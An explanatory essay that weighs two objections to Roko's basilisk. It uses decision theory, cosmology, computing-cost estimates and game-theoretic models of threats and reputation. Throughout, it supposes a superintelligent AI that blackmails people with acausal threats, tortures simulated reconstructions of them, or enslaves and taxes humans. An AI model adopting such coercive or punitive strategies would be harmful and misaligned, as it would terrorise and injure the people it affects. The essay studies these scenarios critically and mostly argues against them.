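# Would a future AI bother to punish humans after exploring the universe, and what if later AIs could punish or alter it?

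## The punishing AI and the two objections

Roko's basilisk is an imagined future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it was possible and did not help to create it. A user called Roko proposed the idea on 23 July 2010 in a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the future of AI. The basilisk of legend kills anyone who meets its eye, and the name fits because, in Roko's argument, the AI would punish only people who have thought about it.

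One objection to the idea that a future AI would punish humans is that an AI with a whole universe to explore would have neither the time nor a motive to come back and do it. Another is that if one punishing AI could exist, others could follow and punish or rewrite it. Whether either objection works depends on what such an AI would be like and how it would make choices.

### What Roko argued

Roko started from a proposal that forum members were already discussing, to build a very powerful AI with the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The forum called this goal "coherent extrapolated volition". Such an AI would do a great deal of good, so it would see every day of delay in building it as a loss. It would prefer that people had worked harder and given more money before it existed.

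The AI can't force people in its past to help create it. But some of those people are trying to predict what it will do. If they predict that it will punish those who held back, they have a reason to help, and the AI arrives sooner. So, Roko suggested, the AI might have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about the risks to human survival and gave less than all of their disposable income towards reducing them.

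The suggestion combines a commitment with an acausal threat. A commitment is an arrangement that makes an agent carry out a threat or promise even when doing so no longer benefits it. An acausal threat works only because the victim predicts what the threatener will do, with no message or physical influence between them. People who never considered the AI are therefore safe, since no threat could have influenced them and the AI has nothing to gain from a policy of threatening them.

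None of this depends on the AI being benevolent. An AI that wanted to cover the planet in paperclip factories would also prefer to have been built earlier. A punishing AI, in the broad sense, is any future AI with a policy of punishing those who did not help create it, whatever its other goals.

In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger (2015) showed that Roko was arguing against building this kind of AI, although many retellings have Roko trying to frighten people into funding AI research. Roko claimed that if people build such an AI, it will punish those who held back. Someone could take that as a reason to donate, but Roko took it as a reason not to build the AI. When another user objected that threats of torture would sooner raise an angry mob against the AI's builders than bring in donations, Roko agreed, replying, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks."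 Roko wanted the goal changed to something that could not use punishment on the people trying to reduce the risks. Bensinger also noted that the websites that describe the basilisk as a fundraising argument, often likening it to Pascal's wager, never cite anyone who used it as one.

Other users promptly rejected the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, thought a future AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. He deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years. The ban brought the idea far more attention than the post had.

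People disagree about how firmly the forum rejected Roko's argument. Bensinger blamed the ban for the myth that LessWrong users lived in fear of the basilisk, since for years users could hardly answer the rumours. A commenter under the same post thought this was too generous to the users. Almost nobody accepted the argument exactly as Roko gave it, the commenter wrote, but many users thought something similar was plausible, and Yudkowsky's ban was evidence of that. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had acted mostly out of anger and, to a lesser extent, out of worry about some repaired version of the argument.

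### Superintelligences and singletons

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Roko's basilisk has to be one because it must work out, perhaps long afterwards, who had heard of it and what they did about it. In many versions it must also punish people who have died, usually by building detailed simulations of them and punishing those. The definition covers only ability, not goals, so we can coherently imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to explore the universe.

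A singleton is a single agent powerful enough to prevent any rival from arising. A superintelligence is not necessarily a singleton, since several might exist side by side, each unable to suppress the others. A world government with a firm enough grip would be a singleton without being an AI. Roko used the word "singleton" for the AI that might have committed itself to punishing people. The assumption that this AI would be a singleton draws on a familiar argument that the first general AI gains a great deal by being first, including the chance to stop others from forming. Another commenter under Bensinger's post relied on the same argument.

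### Two ways of choosing

Most of the argument about the basilisk depends on a disagreement in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this disagreement. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
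|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $10 | $0 |
| Defect | $15 | $1 |

Causal decision theory is the rule that an agent should choose by what its act will cause. A player who follows it reasons that their own move can't affect the other player's. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns $15 instead of $10. If the other player defects, defecting earns $1 instead of nothing. The player therefore defects in both cases. Two players who reason this way leave with $1 each when they could have had $10 each. A player who follows the theory defects even against an atom-for-atom copy that is certain to make the same move. Similarly, once an AI exists, the people who failed to help made their choice years ago, and punishing them can't change it. An AI that follows causal decision theory may still care about what a punishment would cause later.

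In logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory was an early example. In updateless decision theory, from the cryptographer Wei Dai, the agent picks a whole policy (a plan for what to do in every situation it might meet) instead of one act at a time. In the later functional decision theory, the agent chooses the output of the mathematical function it computes. An agent following any of these theories cooperates with an exact copy of itself because it considers only two results possible, $10 each or $1 each.

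Cooperating can be the better choice even when the other player is not certain to run the same procedure. Suppose they run it with probability $q$ and otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns $10q$ dollars on average and defecting earns 1 dollar, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above 1/10. If they would otherwise cooperate, defecting earns more because it can exploit them. It then earns $15 - 14q$ dollars on average, while cooperating always earns 10 dollars, so cooperating is better only when $q$ is above $5/14$, or about 36%. A causal reasoner defects in both cases at every value of $q$.

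One reader disputed this reasoning in the comments under Bensinger's post, arguing that a player whose move a copy is bound to repeat isn't clearly making a decision, and that real opponents run different code, so defecting is right in practice. The reply was that both moves only need to depend on something shared. Neither player has to cause the other's move, just as two sisters have similar genomes though neither made the other's. Bensinger called how to formally define correct decision-making an important open question in philosophy and computer science.

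This matters for the basilisk because someone in 2010 who tries to predict a future AI is, very roughly, trying to run its decision procedure in advance. So an AI that follows a logical decision theory can't dismiss punishment just because the past is over. It has to choose the policy that does best once it counts the effect of people predicting that policy, which isn't necessarily to punish. Someone replying in the same thread suggested that some of these theories probably allow one agent to blackmail another across time and others don't, and added that nobody had formally shown which ones do.

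### The first objection

The objection from time and motive, set out as premises and a conclusion, runs:

1. The AI's aim is to explore the universe.
2. Exploring takes up all of its time until the exploring is done.
3. Humans are then of no use to it.
4. Punishing them would cost it something and gain it nothing.
5. So it will not punish anyone.

The objection that an AI would be busy exploring the universe combines an argument about time with one about motive. The argument about time can show only that punishment would be delayed. The AI might still punish people after it finished exploring, unless the exploring never ends or the AI has lost interest by then. To conclude that it would never punish anyone, the objection needs the premises about motive.

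Those premises could support the conclusion without the ones about time. If punishing uses resources and gains nothing, an AI that doesn't spend resources for no gain will not punish, however idle it is. The list doesn't state that the AI avoids such spending, but the conclusion requires it. Let $c$ be what the AI gives up by punishing and $g$ what it gains, both measured by whatever the AI cares about. The AI punishes only if $g > c$. If $g$ is exactly zero, any positive $c$ rules out punishment, even one minute of work for a machine with the resources of a galaxy. If $g is slightly above zero, the result depends on how small $c$ is, and for a superintelligence it might be very small. So the objection can hold even if punishing takes very little, as long as the gain is zero or at least smaller than $c$.

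So "gains it nothing" is the premise that needs checking, and people new to the subject tend to rely on it. The newcomer who asked about remains also asked why an AI would need to torture people from the past who had not helped to create it, since it must already exist in order to torture anyone. The premise looks almost self-evident if we consider only what the punishment could cause, and only whether it could change the past. Under a logical decision theory, it is a substantive claim about policies and could be true or false. It could also be false for a more ordinary reason, if the punishment would affect the later behaviour of somebody still around.

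The claim that humans are of no use to the AI rules out only one possible gain from punishing them, the work a slave-owner hopes to get by punishing a slave. The threat was never meant to get work out of people after the AI had arrived, and most of the people under threat would be long dead.

The AI's stated aim of exploring the universe matters in a similarly limited way. It rules out an AI that values punishment for its own sake, which would have a motive to punish under any decision theory. But the aim doesn't exempt the AI from Roko's argument, because an AI that wants to explore might also wish it had set out sooner.

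### The second objection

Suppose the first objection fails, and there is an AI that would punish people if left to itself. The second objection is that it may not be left to itself:

1. If one punishing AI can arise, so can a later and stronger one.
2. The later one could punish the first, or alter it.
3. So nobody can rely on the first one's threat.

The objection assumes that a later, stronger AI will exist. A singleton by definition prevents any rival from arising, so if the first punishing AI is a singleton, a stronger one can appear only with its permission. Since Roko's post assumed a singleton, the objection has to reject that assumption. It works only if the first AI is powerful enough to punish people, perhaps including dead ones, but not powerful enough, or not careful enough, to prevent successors.

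The closest published argument to this objection is in a blog post, *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020), but it gives the advantage to the earlier AI, while the objection needs the later AI to have it. The post imagines a creature built in 2115 that punishes everyone who did not create it and destroys all creatures of a second type. A creature of that second type, due in 2120, would punish everyone who did not create it. The post argues that if the first creature is possible, the second is not, because the first would destroy it at once.

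"Punish the first, or alter it" describes two different ways a later AI could protect humans. Punishment can protect them only by deterrence: the first AI has to foresee what the later one will do to punishers, and care about it. The later AI also needs a reason to carry out the punishment, which raises the same question about motive that the first objection raises about punishing humans. Alteration, or tampering, means that a later AI changes, replaces or deletes an earlier AI, or the goals and plans it left running. This doesn't require the first AI to foresee anything, but it has to happen in time. If the 2115 creature finishes punishing people in its first year, a stronger and kinder successor in 2120 is four years too late to prevent any of it.

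A later AI that could rewrite the first might instead leave it alone, or approve of the punishments and continue them. To support a conclusion about what people should expect, the objection needs some account of what later AIs would want and how likely they are to want it.

The objection that a later AI could step in succeeds only if it makes the threat too uncertain to work. If there is an even chance that a successor will intervene before the punishing starts, the first AI's threat is unreliable, but people still face an even chance of punishment. The threat would stop working if people no longer changed their behavior because of it, or if the AI, foreseeing that, had no reason to make it.

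## Would it lack the time?

An AI would probably explore the universe very differently from a lone traveller, who would have to break off the journey and come home to punish anyone. Punishing humans might also take it very little work. The objection from time and motive may therefore be wrong to assume that exploring would occupy an AI completely until it had finished.

### How much there is to explore

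"Mapping the universe" could mean mapping the part we can see or the part we can still reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated the size of both using the standard model of cosmology. The observable universe, the part whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. The affectable universe, Ord's name for the part that anything leaving Earth today could ever reach, has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Both radii are present-day distances. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe has $(16.5/46.4)^3$, or about 4.5%, of the volume of the observable universe. Ord estimated that it contains about 20 billion of the observable universe's 400 billion galaxies.

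The reachable part is smaller because space is expanding. Gravity holds our own small group of galaxies together, but the gaps between groups are growing at an accelerating rate. The unidentified cause of this acceleration is called dark energy. Light that leaves now for a distant galaxy will reach it only if the galaxy is within 16.5 billion light years today, because the gap ahead widens as the light travels. No spacecraft could reach a galaxy beyond that distance either, because nothing travels faster than light. Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, gives figures that agree with Ord's. Galaxies whose light has stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength are just now passing out of reach. We still see them by light that left them billions of years ago, but the light they emit today will never reach us.

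About three more galaxies become unreachable every year, or one in five billion of those still reachable. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only our own group of 55 galaxies would remain within reach. An AI that wanted to explore as much as possible would have some reason to start early, but a delay of a few hours would make almost no difference to how much it could explore.

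A complete map is impossible in any case. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* points out that the universe is much bigger than its observable part, unless it is so small that we can already see all of it. No signal reaches us from beyond that part. A probe near the edge of the affectable universe could see a little further, but by Ord's calculation, nothing beyond 79.4 billion light years from Earth.

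Collecting the results is harder still. A probe that goes more than 8.2 billion light years from home can never return, and neither can any signal it sends from there. A central archive could therefore receive reports from about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and the rest of the map would stay scattered among places that can't all communicate. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) adds two limits that better instruments can't remove. Observers have only one universe to sample, which limits what they can infer about its largest features, and physical laws seem to cap how much information any bounded region can hold.

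If the AI insisted on a complete map before doing anything else, it would never do anything else. This is the most favourable reading of the argument about time, but it requires a strange AI, because mapping could go on forever without using all of the AI's resources at every moment. The travelling would also come to an end. Ord calculated that explorers moving at or near the speed of light would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. Once expansion had isolated each group of galaxies, a copy of the AI in one of them would have nowhere new to go and trillions of years before the last stars went dark. Even an AI that put off everything else until it ran out of destinations would then have far more spare time than it had spent exploring.

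### If dark energy is changing

Ord assumed that dark energy keeps a constant density, but newer measurements have put that in doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) measures distances across the universe from millions of galaxies. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) puts the combined evidence for changing dark energy at around three sigma, a result that chance alone would produce about once in 370 tries. *Beyond $j=1$* (2026) gives three to four sigma but notes that the various results are not independent, so they can't simply be added up. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (November 2026) reported that the final results of another large project, the Dark Energy Survey, didn't quite fit the standard model either. The expansion is still speeding up (Lea, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, June 2026), but dark energy could be weakening and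 still be strong enough to cause that.

What this would mean for an explorer depends on a number called $w$, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has $w = -1$. Ord showed that the number of reachable galaxies stays finite if $w$ lies anywhere between $-1$ and $-1/3$. If it lies between $-1/3$ and 0, the limit disappears and a traveller could pass any number of galaxies. The DESI fit uses a formula in which $w$ changes with the size of the universe:

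$$w = w_0 + w_a(1 - a)$$

Here $a$ is the scale of the universe relative to today. The best fit has $w_0$ near $-0.7$ and $w_a$ near $-1$, so $w$ passes $-1/3$ once distances have grown by about 37%, and it keeps rising. But the formula describes the past, and cosmologists have no strong reason to trust it that far into the future.

The universe might collapse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one simple model of fading dark energy and found a 93.8% probability that expansion in that model eventually reverses. The figure depends on the model being right and on the assumptions used. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, described a collapse as only a remote possibility. A collapse would give the AI a deadline, and an unlimited universe would give it endless places to visit. In either case, the AI would lack the time to punish humans only if exploring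 needed the whole AI at once.

### Exploring by copies

A lone traveller could see very little of the reachable universe. Whatever its route, a journey at the speed of light that starts now covers at most 16.5 billion light years, measured on today's scale, and galaxies are typically millions of light years apart. Even at one million light years per hop, the traveller would visit only about 16,500 galaxies, fewer than one in a million of those within reach. An AI seriously interested in exploring would send out copies of itself, or at least machines that copy themselves.

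In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization could do this without new physics. Automated factories would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. Each batch of mirrors would power more mining, so the work would speed up, and Mercury would be gone in about 31 years. The swarm would then power launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a machine weighing about 30 grams, which would land on a planet or asteroid, copy itself and spread through its new galaxy.

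Probes launched at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, those at 80% could reach 762 million, and those at 99% could reach 4.1 billion. (Ord's figure of 20 billion is higher mainly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies and let their probes slow down as space expanded.) Of these plans, the one at 80% would use the most energy, equal to six hours of the Sun's output. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the same plan would need about 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still very little compared with a journey of billions of years.

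Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If intergalactic space held ten times as many large dust grains, even leaving our own group of galaxies would be difficult. The AI would then have less to explore, so it wouldn't be any busier.

Once the probes have left, the system at home still has the Sun, the mirrors and whatever computers it has built, and it has almost no exploring to do for a very long time. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, so the first report from there would arrive more than five million years after launch. A copy of the AI that stayed behind could punish people during the wait, without any of the probes having to return. If the AI refused to make full copies of itself, perhaps because it worried that their goals would change over such long periods, it could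 send simpler probes and stay at home.

### Reconstructing the dead

A copy of the AI that stayed on Earth could start punishing people at once, while many of its targets were still alive. But the objection describes an AI that explores first. Even at the speed of light, crossing the Milky Way and returning would take around 200,000 years. By the time the AI had reached half of the available galaxies, today's humans would have been dead for about 30 billion years, and the Sun would have burned out long before. After any substantial exploration, the AI could punish only simulated reconstructions of the dead.

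Storing the necessary information would be easy. Armstrong and Sandberg took 100 terabytes as a reasonable figure for the connections in one human brain, which is about $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ bits for eight billion people. They considered a diamond that stores $5 \times 10^{22}$ bits per gram using two kinds of carbon atom. The data for all of humanity would fit in about 130 grams of it.

Getting the information is much harder. Armstrong and Sandberg cited an estimate of $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ bits for all the data in the human world. The world has produced far more since, but that total is about 2,700 times too small for eight billion brains, and most of it was never about anyone's brain. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because human brains have much in common and the AI could fill in the shared parts from general knowledge. It would still lack whatever made one person different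 from another and left no trace outside that person's head.

Some of that would survive in letters, messages, photographs, medical scans, DNA and the memories of friends. The fine structure of the brain would not, because it breaks down soon after death unless somebody preserves it. Physicists generally think that the laws of nature never destroy information completely, but a superintelligence would need the traces to run the decay backwards, and they spread into soil, air and heat. Some of the heat leaves Earth as infrared light, which a probe that sets out later can never catch. That part of the record is lost unless something in space happens to reflect the light back.

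The AI would also have to work out whom to punish. Bank records might show what someone donated, but not whether a person who read about the basilisk on a friend's phone in 2014 understood the idea or forgot it by the next morning.

An AI that arrived while these people were alive could avoid much of the difficulty by scanning their brains and questioning them before they died. It would have to do that before leaving to explore, or leave something behind to do it. For people who died before it arrived, the AI could only build somebody who fitted the surviving records, and a great many different people might fit. Philosophers disagree about whether even a perfect copy of a dead person would be that person. If the AI could make only a rough copy, people today have more reason to doubt that the threat concerns them, which affects whether the threat could be worthwhile.

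### What the punishment would cost

Suppose the AI settles for its best guess at each person. We can work out how much computing this would take from rough figures in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain takes between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second, and used an estimate of $10^{42}$ operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but it breaks no known physical law.

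Take $10^{15}$ operations per second for a brain, and let the AI punish all eight billion people now alive for a billion subjective years each. A year has about $3.16 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the total is

$$10^{15} \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^9 \times (3.16 \times 10^7) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{41}$$

operations. The planet-sized computer does that much work in a quarter of a second. The sentence is absurdly harsh. By Bostrom's count of 100 billion people living 50 years each, it contains about 1.6 million times as much experience as all of human history. It also covers everyone alive, when the basilisk would be interested only in the few who had heard of it.

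The brain estimate could be badly wrong, so the table shows how the result changes with it. The last two rows go far beyond Bostrom's range, in case a faithful simulation has to follow the electrical and chemical details inside every cell.

| Operations per second for one brain | Total operations | Time at the computer's full output |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{40}$ | 0.025 seconds |
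| $10^{15}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{41}$ | 0.25 seconds |
| $10^{17}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{43}$ | 25 seconds |
| $10^{22}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{48}$ | 29 days |
| $10^{25}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{51}$ | 80 years |

The computer might also be slower than estimated. If it were a million times slower, the quarter of a second would become about three days.

These times measure the amount of work, and the punishment would last longer. A computer can run eight billion lives side by side, but it has to run each life in order, because every moment of experience depends on the one before. If the simulation runs $k$ times faster than real life, a billion subjective years takes $10^9/k$ years. Bostrom mentioned a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would do $10^{21}$ operations per second. If simulating one second of a brain's activity takes $10^{15}$ operations, that computer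 could run one brain a million times faster than real life, and a billion subjective years would take a thousand years.

The AI would need one cube for each person. At a cubic centimetre each, eight billion cubes would fill about three Olympic swimming pools. They would use roughly one part in 125 billion of the planet-sized computer's capacity, leaving the rest for exploring. Even without any speed-up, the punishment would be over after a billion years, long before the probes had reached half of their galaxies.

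The energy needed is small too. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature. At room temperature, and with one erased bit per operation, the whole punishment would need about $7 \times 10^{20}$ joules, which the Sun gives off in two millionths of a second. A real computer would waste far more. If it erased a million bits per operation, it would use about two seconds of the Sun's output, compared with six hours of output for launching the probes.

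Waiting might further reduce the energy needed for the punishment. The universe cools as it expands, and Ord noted that the same energy might power a trillion times as much computation in 500 billion years. But he warned that hardware may never work at such low temperatures, and other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help.

Punishing people would take little computing time if the AI accepted approximate reconstructions of them, but could take far more if it demanded certainty and some information was missing. Suppose it lacks 100 bits that matter to who somebody was. To be certain of punishing the right person, it would have to simulate all $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possibilities. Simulating each for a billion years would occupy the planet-sized computer for more than a trillion years for that one victim. With only 20 bits missing per person, it could simulate every possibility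 for all eight billion people, again for a billion years each, in about three days of full output.

An AI that accepts approximations still loses something by punishing people, and we can measure that loss, $c$, in stars. Suppose the AI stopped its entire project for a quarter of a second to do the punishing, and launched its probes that much later. The expansion of the universe carries thousands of stars out of reach every second, so the AI would lose about a thousand stars it could otherwise have visited. That is less than two parts in a billion billion of everything within reach, so lack of time is a weak objection. But $c$ is still above zero, and an AI that cared only about exploring would prefer the thousand stars unless punishing people gained it something.

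## Would it have a motive once it exists?

Suppose people could have brought the exploring AI into existence ten years sooner and didn't. At three galaxies lost a year, it lost about thirty galaxies to the delay. Once it exists, punishing those people would use up a thousand stars and wouldn't bring the galaxies back.

This was also Yudkowsky's objection to Roko. In 2014 he called it the "most blatant obstacle" to the idea, according to LessWrong's article on the basilisk.

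A superintelligence might not mind using a thousand stars out of so many, but that gives it no more reason to punish humans than to do any other pointless thing with the same resources, such as carving its name on the Moon.

### A game with two moves

We can model the situation as a game. A person who has heard of the AI moves first and either helps or holds back. Once the AI exists, it sees what the person did and, if they held back, either punishes them or leaves them alone. Let $h$ be the person's loss from helping, $P$ the person's loss from being punished, $B$ the AI's gain from the help, and $c$ the AI's loss from punishing. All four are positive, and $P$ is larger than $h$.

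| Person's move | AI's move | Person's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | None | $-h$ | $B$ |
| Holds back | Leaves them alone | $0$ | $0$ |
| Holds back | Punishes them | $-P$ | $-c$ |

The game assumes that the AI will be built whatever this one person does, and that their help only means it is built sooner. If nobody helped and the AI were never built, it could not punish anyone.

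Backward induction solves a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player will do what is best for it at that point. At the last move, the AI chooses between $0$ for leaving the person alone and $-c$ for punishing them, so it leaves them alone. The person can foresee this and chooses between $-h$ for helping and $0$ for not helping, so the person doesn't help. $B$ doesn't affect the AI's choice, because by then the AI has either already received the help or not. Threatening a worse punishment doesn't change the outcome, because it only raises $P$, which matters only to a person who expects the AI to carry out the threat.

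The game has a second Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. In this one, the AI plans to punish anyone who holds back, so the person helps. A person who held back would get $-P$ instead of $-h$, and the AI loses nothing by planning to punish as long as the person helps. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that the AI would have no reason to carry out if the person held back anyway.

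The German economist Reinhard Selten found a way to exclude outcomes of this kind, in papers that Academia Europaea's *Reinhard Selten* dates to 1965 and 1975. He required each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. Presenting the Nobel prize that Selten shared in 1994, Mäler, in *Award ceremony speech*, called threats that fail this test "empty". The AI's threat fails it unless the AI has somehow bound itself in advance to carry it out, which would change the game.

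### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Selten applied the same reasoning to a chain store and got a result that he didn't much like. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes the game. The chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens and the chain shares the market, they earn 2 each. If the chain starts a price war instead, they both earn nothing.

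In town 20, the last one, the chain has no more rivals to frighten, so it shares the market. The rival in town 19 can work out that a price war there wouldn't change this, so the chain has no reason to fight in town 19 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every rival opens a shop, the chain shares every time, and it earns 40 in total.

Accommodating every rival seems a poor way to run a chain store. Trockel calculated that if the chain fought the first seven rivals and scared off the next nine, it would already have earned 45, with four towns left. Selten accepted that the backward induction was logically valid, but said he would still fight in the chain's place. He attributed this to the limits of human reasoning, which doesn't help much in predicting what a superintelligence would do.

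Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found an explanation that doesn't require anyone to reason badly. They supposed that the rivals can't be quite sure whether the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share even in a single town. An ordinary chain then has a reason to act like a strong one. If it shares even once, every later rival will know that it isn't strong and will open a shop. In the early towns, losing that reputation costs more than a price war.

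They worked out how much doubt this takes. Let $b$ be what a rival gains by opening if the chain shares, and $1 - b$ what it loses if the chain fights. With $n$ towns left, including its own, a rival stays out if it thinks the chain has more than a $b^n$ chance of being strong. In Selten's version a rival's possible gain equals its possible loss, so $b$ is 1/2. Since $(1/2)^{10}$ is 1/1024, believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong is enough to keep the first eleven rivals out. The chain earns 55 from those towns alone, without fighting.

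Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with a chain that always loses money by fighting. The chain's rivals only suspect that it might be following a fixed rule, such as always starting a price war. As that suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the chance of a price war, but the fear of one still keeps some rivals out. Their real example was the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used to undercut newcomers, though they admitted it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter other newcomers too.

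Under ordinary causal decision theory, punishing someone for a past act can benefit the punisher if somebody else is watching, still has a choice to make, and isn't sure what the punisher is like. Milgrom and Roberts pointed out that with a single rival, the threat to punish is a bluff.

### Who would watch a lone superintelligence?

People can create the basilisk only once. By the time it can punish anyone, everyone has already decided whether to help create it, so it has no one left to deter. A chain store with a branch in only one town is in the same position, because it has no competitors in other towns to scare off by starting a price war with a local rival.

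It could still want a reputation for harshness more generally, so that living people obey its orders or stay away from its machines. But then it would do better to punish people who disobey now. Someone who held back in 2014 can't undo that. If the AI will punish them for it whatever they do next, they have little reason to cooperate and some reason to join a resistance. An amnesty for anyone who cooperates from now on would probably serve the AI better.

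A reputation is most useful early on, when there are many people left to impress. An AI that waited until after exploring the universe to punish humans would gain little from it, because today's humans would be long dead and the AI might have no further plans that anyone could disrupt. A young AI that still depended on people would have a much stronger motive, but it would have to act before it set off.

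If the AI is a singleton, by definition it has no rivals to impress. It might have many copies of itself, but copies that share its goals don't need frightening, and torturing humans would be an odd way to warn any it feared would drift from those goals. A later AI could be an audience if the first one failed to prevent it from arising, and so could an alien civilization that its probes encountered.

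Aliens are a more serious problem for the premise than they may seem, because punishing takes so few resources. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-billion chance that a reputation for punishing would save it ten galaxies of a hundred billion stars each. The expected gain is a thousand stars, which is as much as the punishment would use. With $c$ this small, the premise that punishing "gains it nothing" has to be almost exactly true.

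Even so, it isn't clear that aliens would push the AI towards punishing people. Kreps and Wilson noted that a player may want a reputation for being benevolent instead of tough. Aliens who learned that the AI had tortured billions of people for not donating to it might decide to destroy it while they could. An AI that didn't know whether it would meet somebody stronger could easily prefer to look harmless. If it did want to look fierce, it could fake the punishment, because nobody outside the computer can see whether a simulated person is really suffering.

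### If it wants people's work

The objection from time and motive is that humans will be of no use to the AI. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026), which first appeared in 2025, models a case in which humans are useful. The AI cares nothing for human welfare and wants to make paperclips, and people produce the zinc it needs. In one version of the model, they can neither resist the AI nor escape it.

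The AI can take everything at once, or it can tax people and leave them enough to make working worthwhile. Let $S$ be what it gets in the first period by taking everything and $s$ the smaller amount it gets in each later period, because people no longer bother to produce much. Let $T$ be what taxation brings in every period, and let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values the next period compared with this one. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if

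$$\delta(S - s) \geq S - T$$

If taking everything yields 100 once and then 10 a period, while taxing yields 40 a period, the AI taxes whenever its discount factor $\delta$ is at least 2/3. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has most of its existence ahead of it. Such an AI would look after its workers even if it enslaved them, and it would avoid torturing them insofar as torture lowers their output.

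That "insofar as" allows for an exception, because slave-owners have often used pain to get more work out of people. An AI might do the same if threats worked better than rewards. But it would be punishing people for working too little now, and would have no reason to single out those who failed to help create it. It might even have a reason not to punish them. Thompson suggests that the AI could gain by limiting its own power, for instance by promising a fixed tax and a fair procedure before it takes anything, because people produce more when they trust that they will keep some of what they make. Punishing people for what they did before the AI had made any rules would damage that trust and take the victims away from their work.

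A superintelligence might not need human labour for long. Thompson answers that people could still be worth employing even if the AI were better at everything, because its own time would be worth more on harder problems. But the AI could also build simple machines for the dull jobs, and they might make better use of the land and energy that people live on. People would then be in its way, which is dangerous in itself. Clearing them away would harm those who had helped as much as anyone else, so it would not be punishment.

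Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has little reason to take anything from humans. It could still harm them as a side effect of its projects, much as a factory's pollution harms people downwind. The AI explorer in the objection most resembles this one.

### If it wants to punish

The no-motive argument fails for an AI that values punishment for its own sake. Punishing would give it a payoff above zero in the two-move game, so backward induction would end in punishment. Such an AI is like the strong chain store in Kreps and Wilson's model, which is better off fighting even in the last town.

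An AI that learned its values from people might come to have such a goal, since many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits. It would also have to judge that not helping to build it was a serious wrong. Few humans would agree, and far fewer would think that torture was the right penalty. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky denied that the basilisk could count as a friendly AI, since torture and blackmail go against common human values. So an AI that had learned human values well would be unlikely to have this goal. An AI could still acquire it through a fault in its training, or because somebody built it in on purpose.

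The basilisk threat depends on an AI with a very specific motive. It must take satisfaction in punishing those who held back and leave the helpers alone. Plain cruelty wouldn't be enough, because an AI that enjoyed hurting people would have no reason to spare the ones who had helped it, and if it hurt everybody, helping would protect no one.

The mere possibility of such an AI might still influence people. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI wants to punish those who held back, and suppose that it otherwise has no motive to. A person who holds back can expect to lose $pP$, so helping looks better to them if

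$$p > \frac{h}{P}$$

If being punished would be a million times as bad as helping, a chance of punishment slightly above one in a million is enough reason to help. The same rule applies in the chain-store game when only one town is left. An ordinary AI, with no desire to punish, would therefore benefit from the help people gave for fear that it might be vindictive. It would then punish nobody, because it would have no later use for a reputation for punishing. So the threat might work on some people even if the premise about motive is true of nearly every AI that could exist. People's fear doesn't refute that premise, which is about what the AI would do.

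### If it only wants to understand

The exploring AI in the objection may care more about what it learns than how far it travels, and people are part of what it could learn about. In July 2023 Elon Musk, who had just founded the AI company xAI, suggested that this would keep humans safe. Musk wanted xAI's AI to be as curious as possible about the universe, and said such an AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not".

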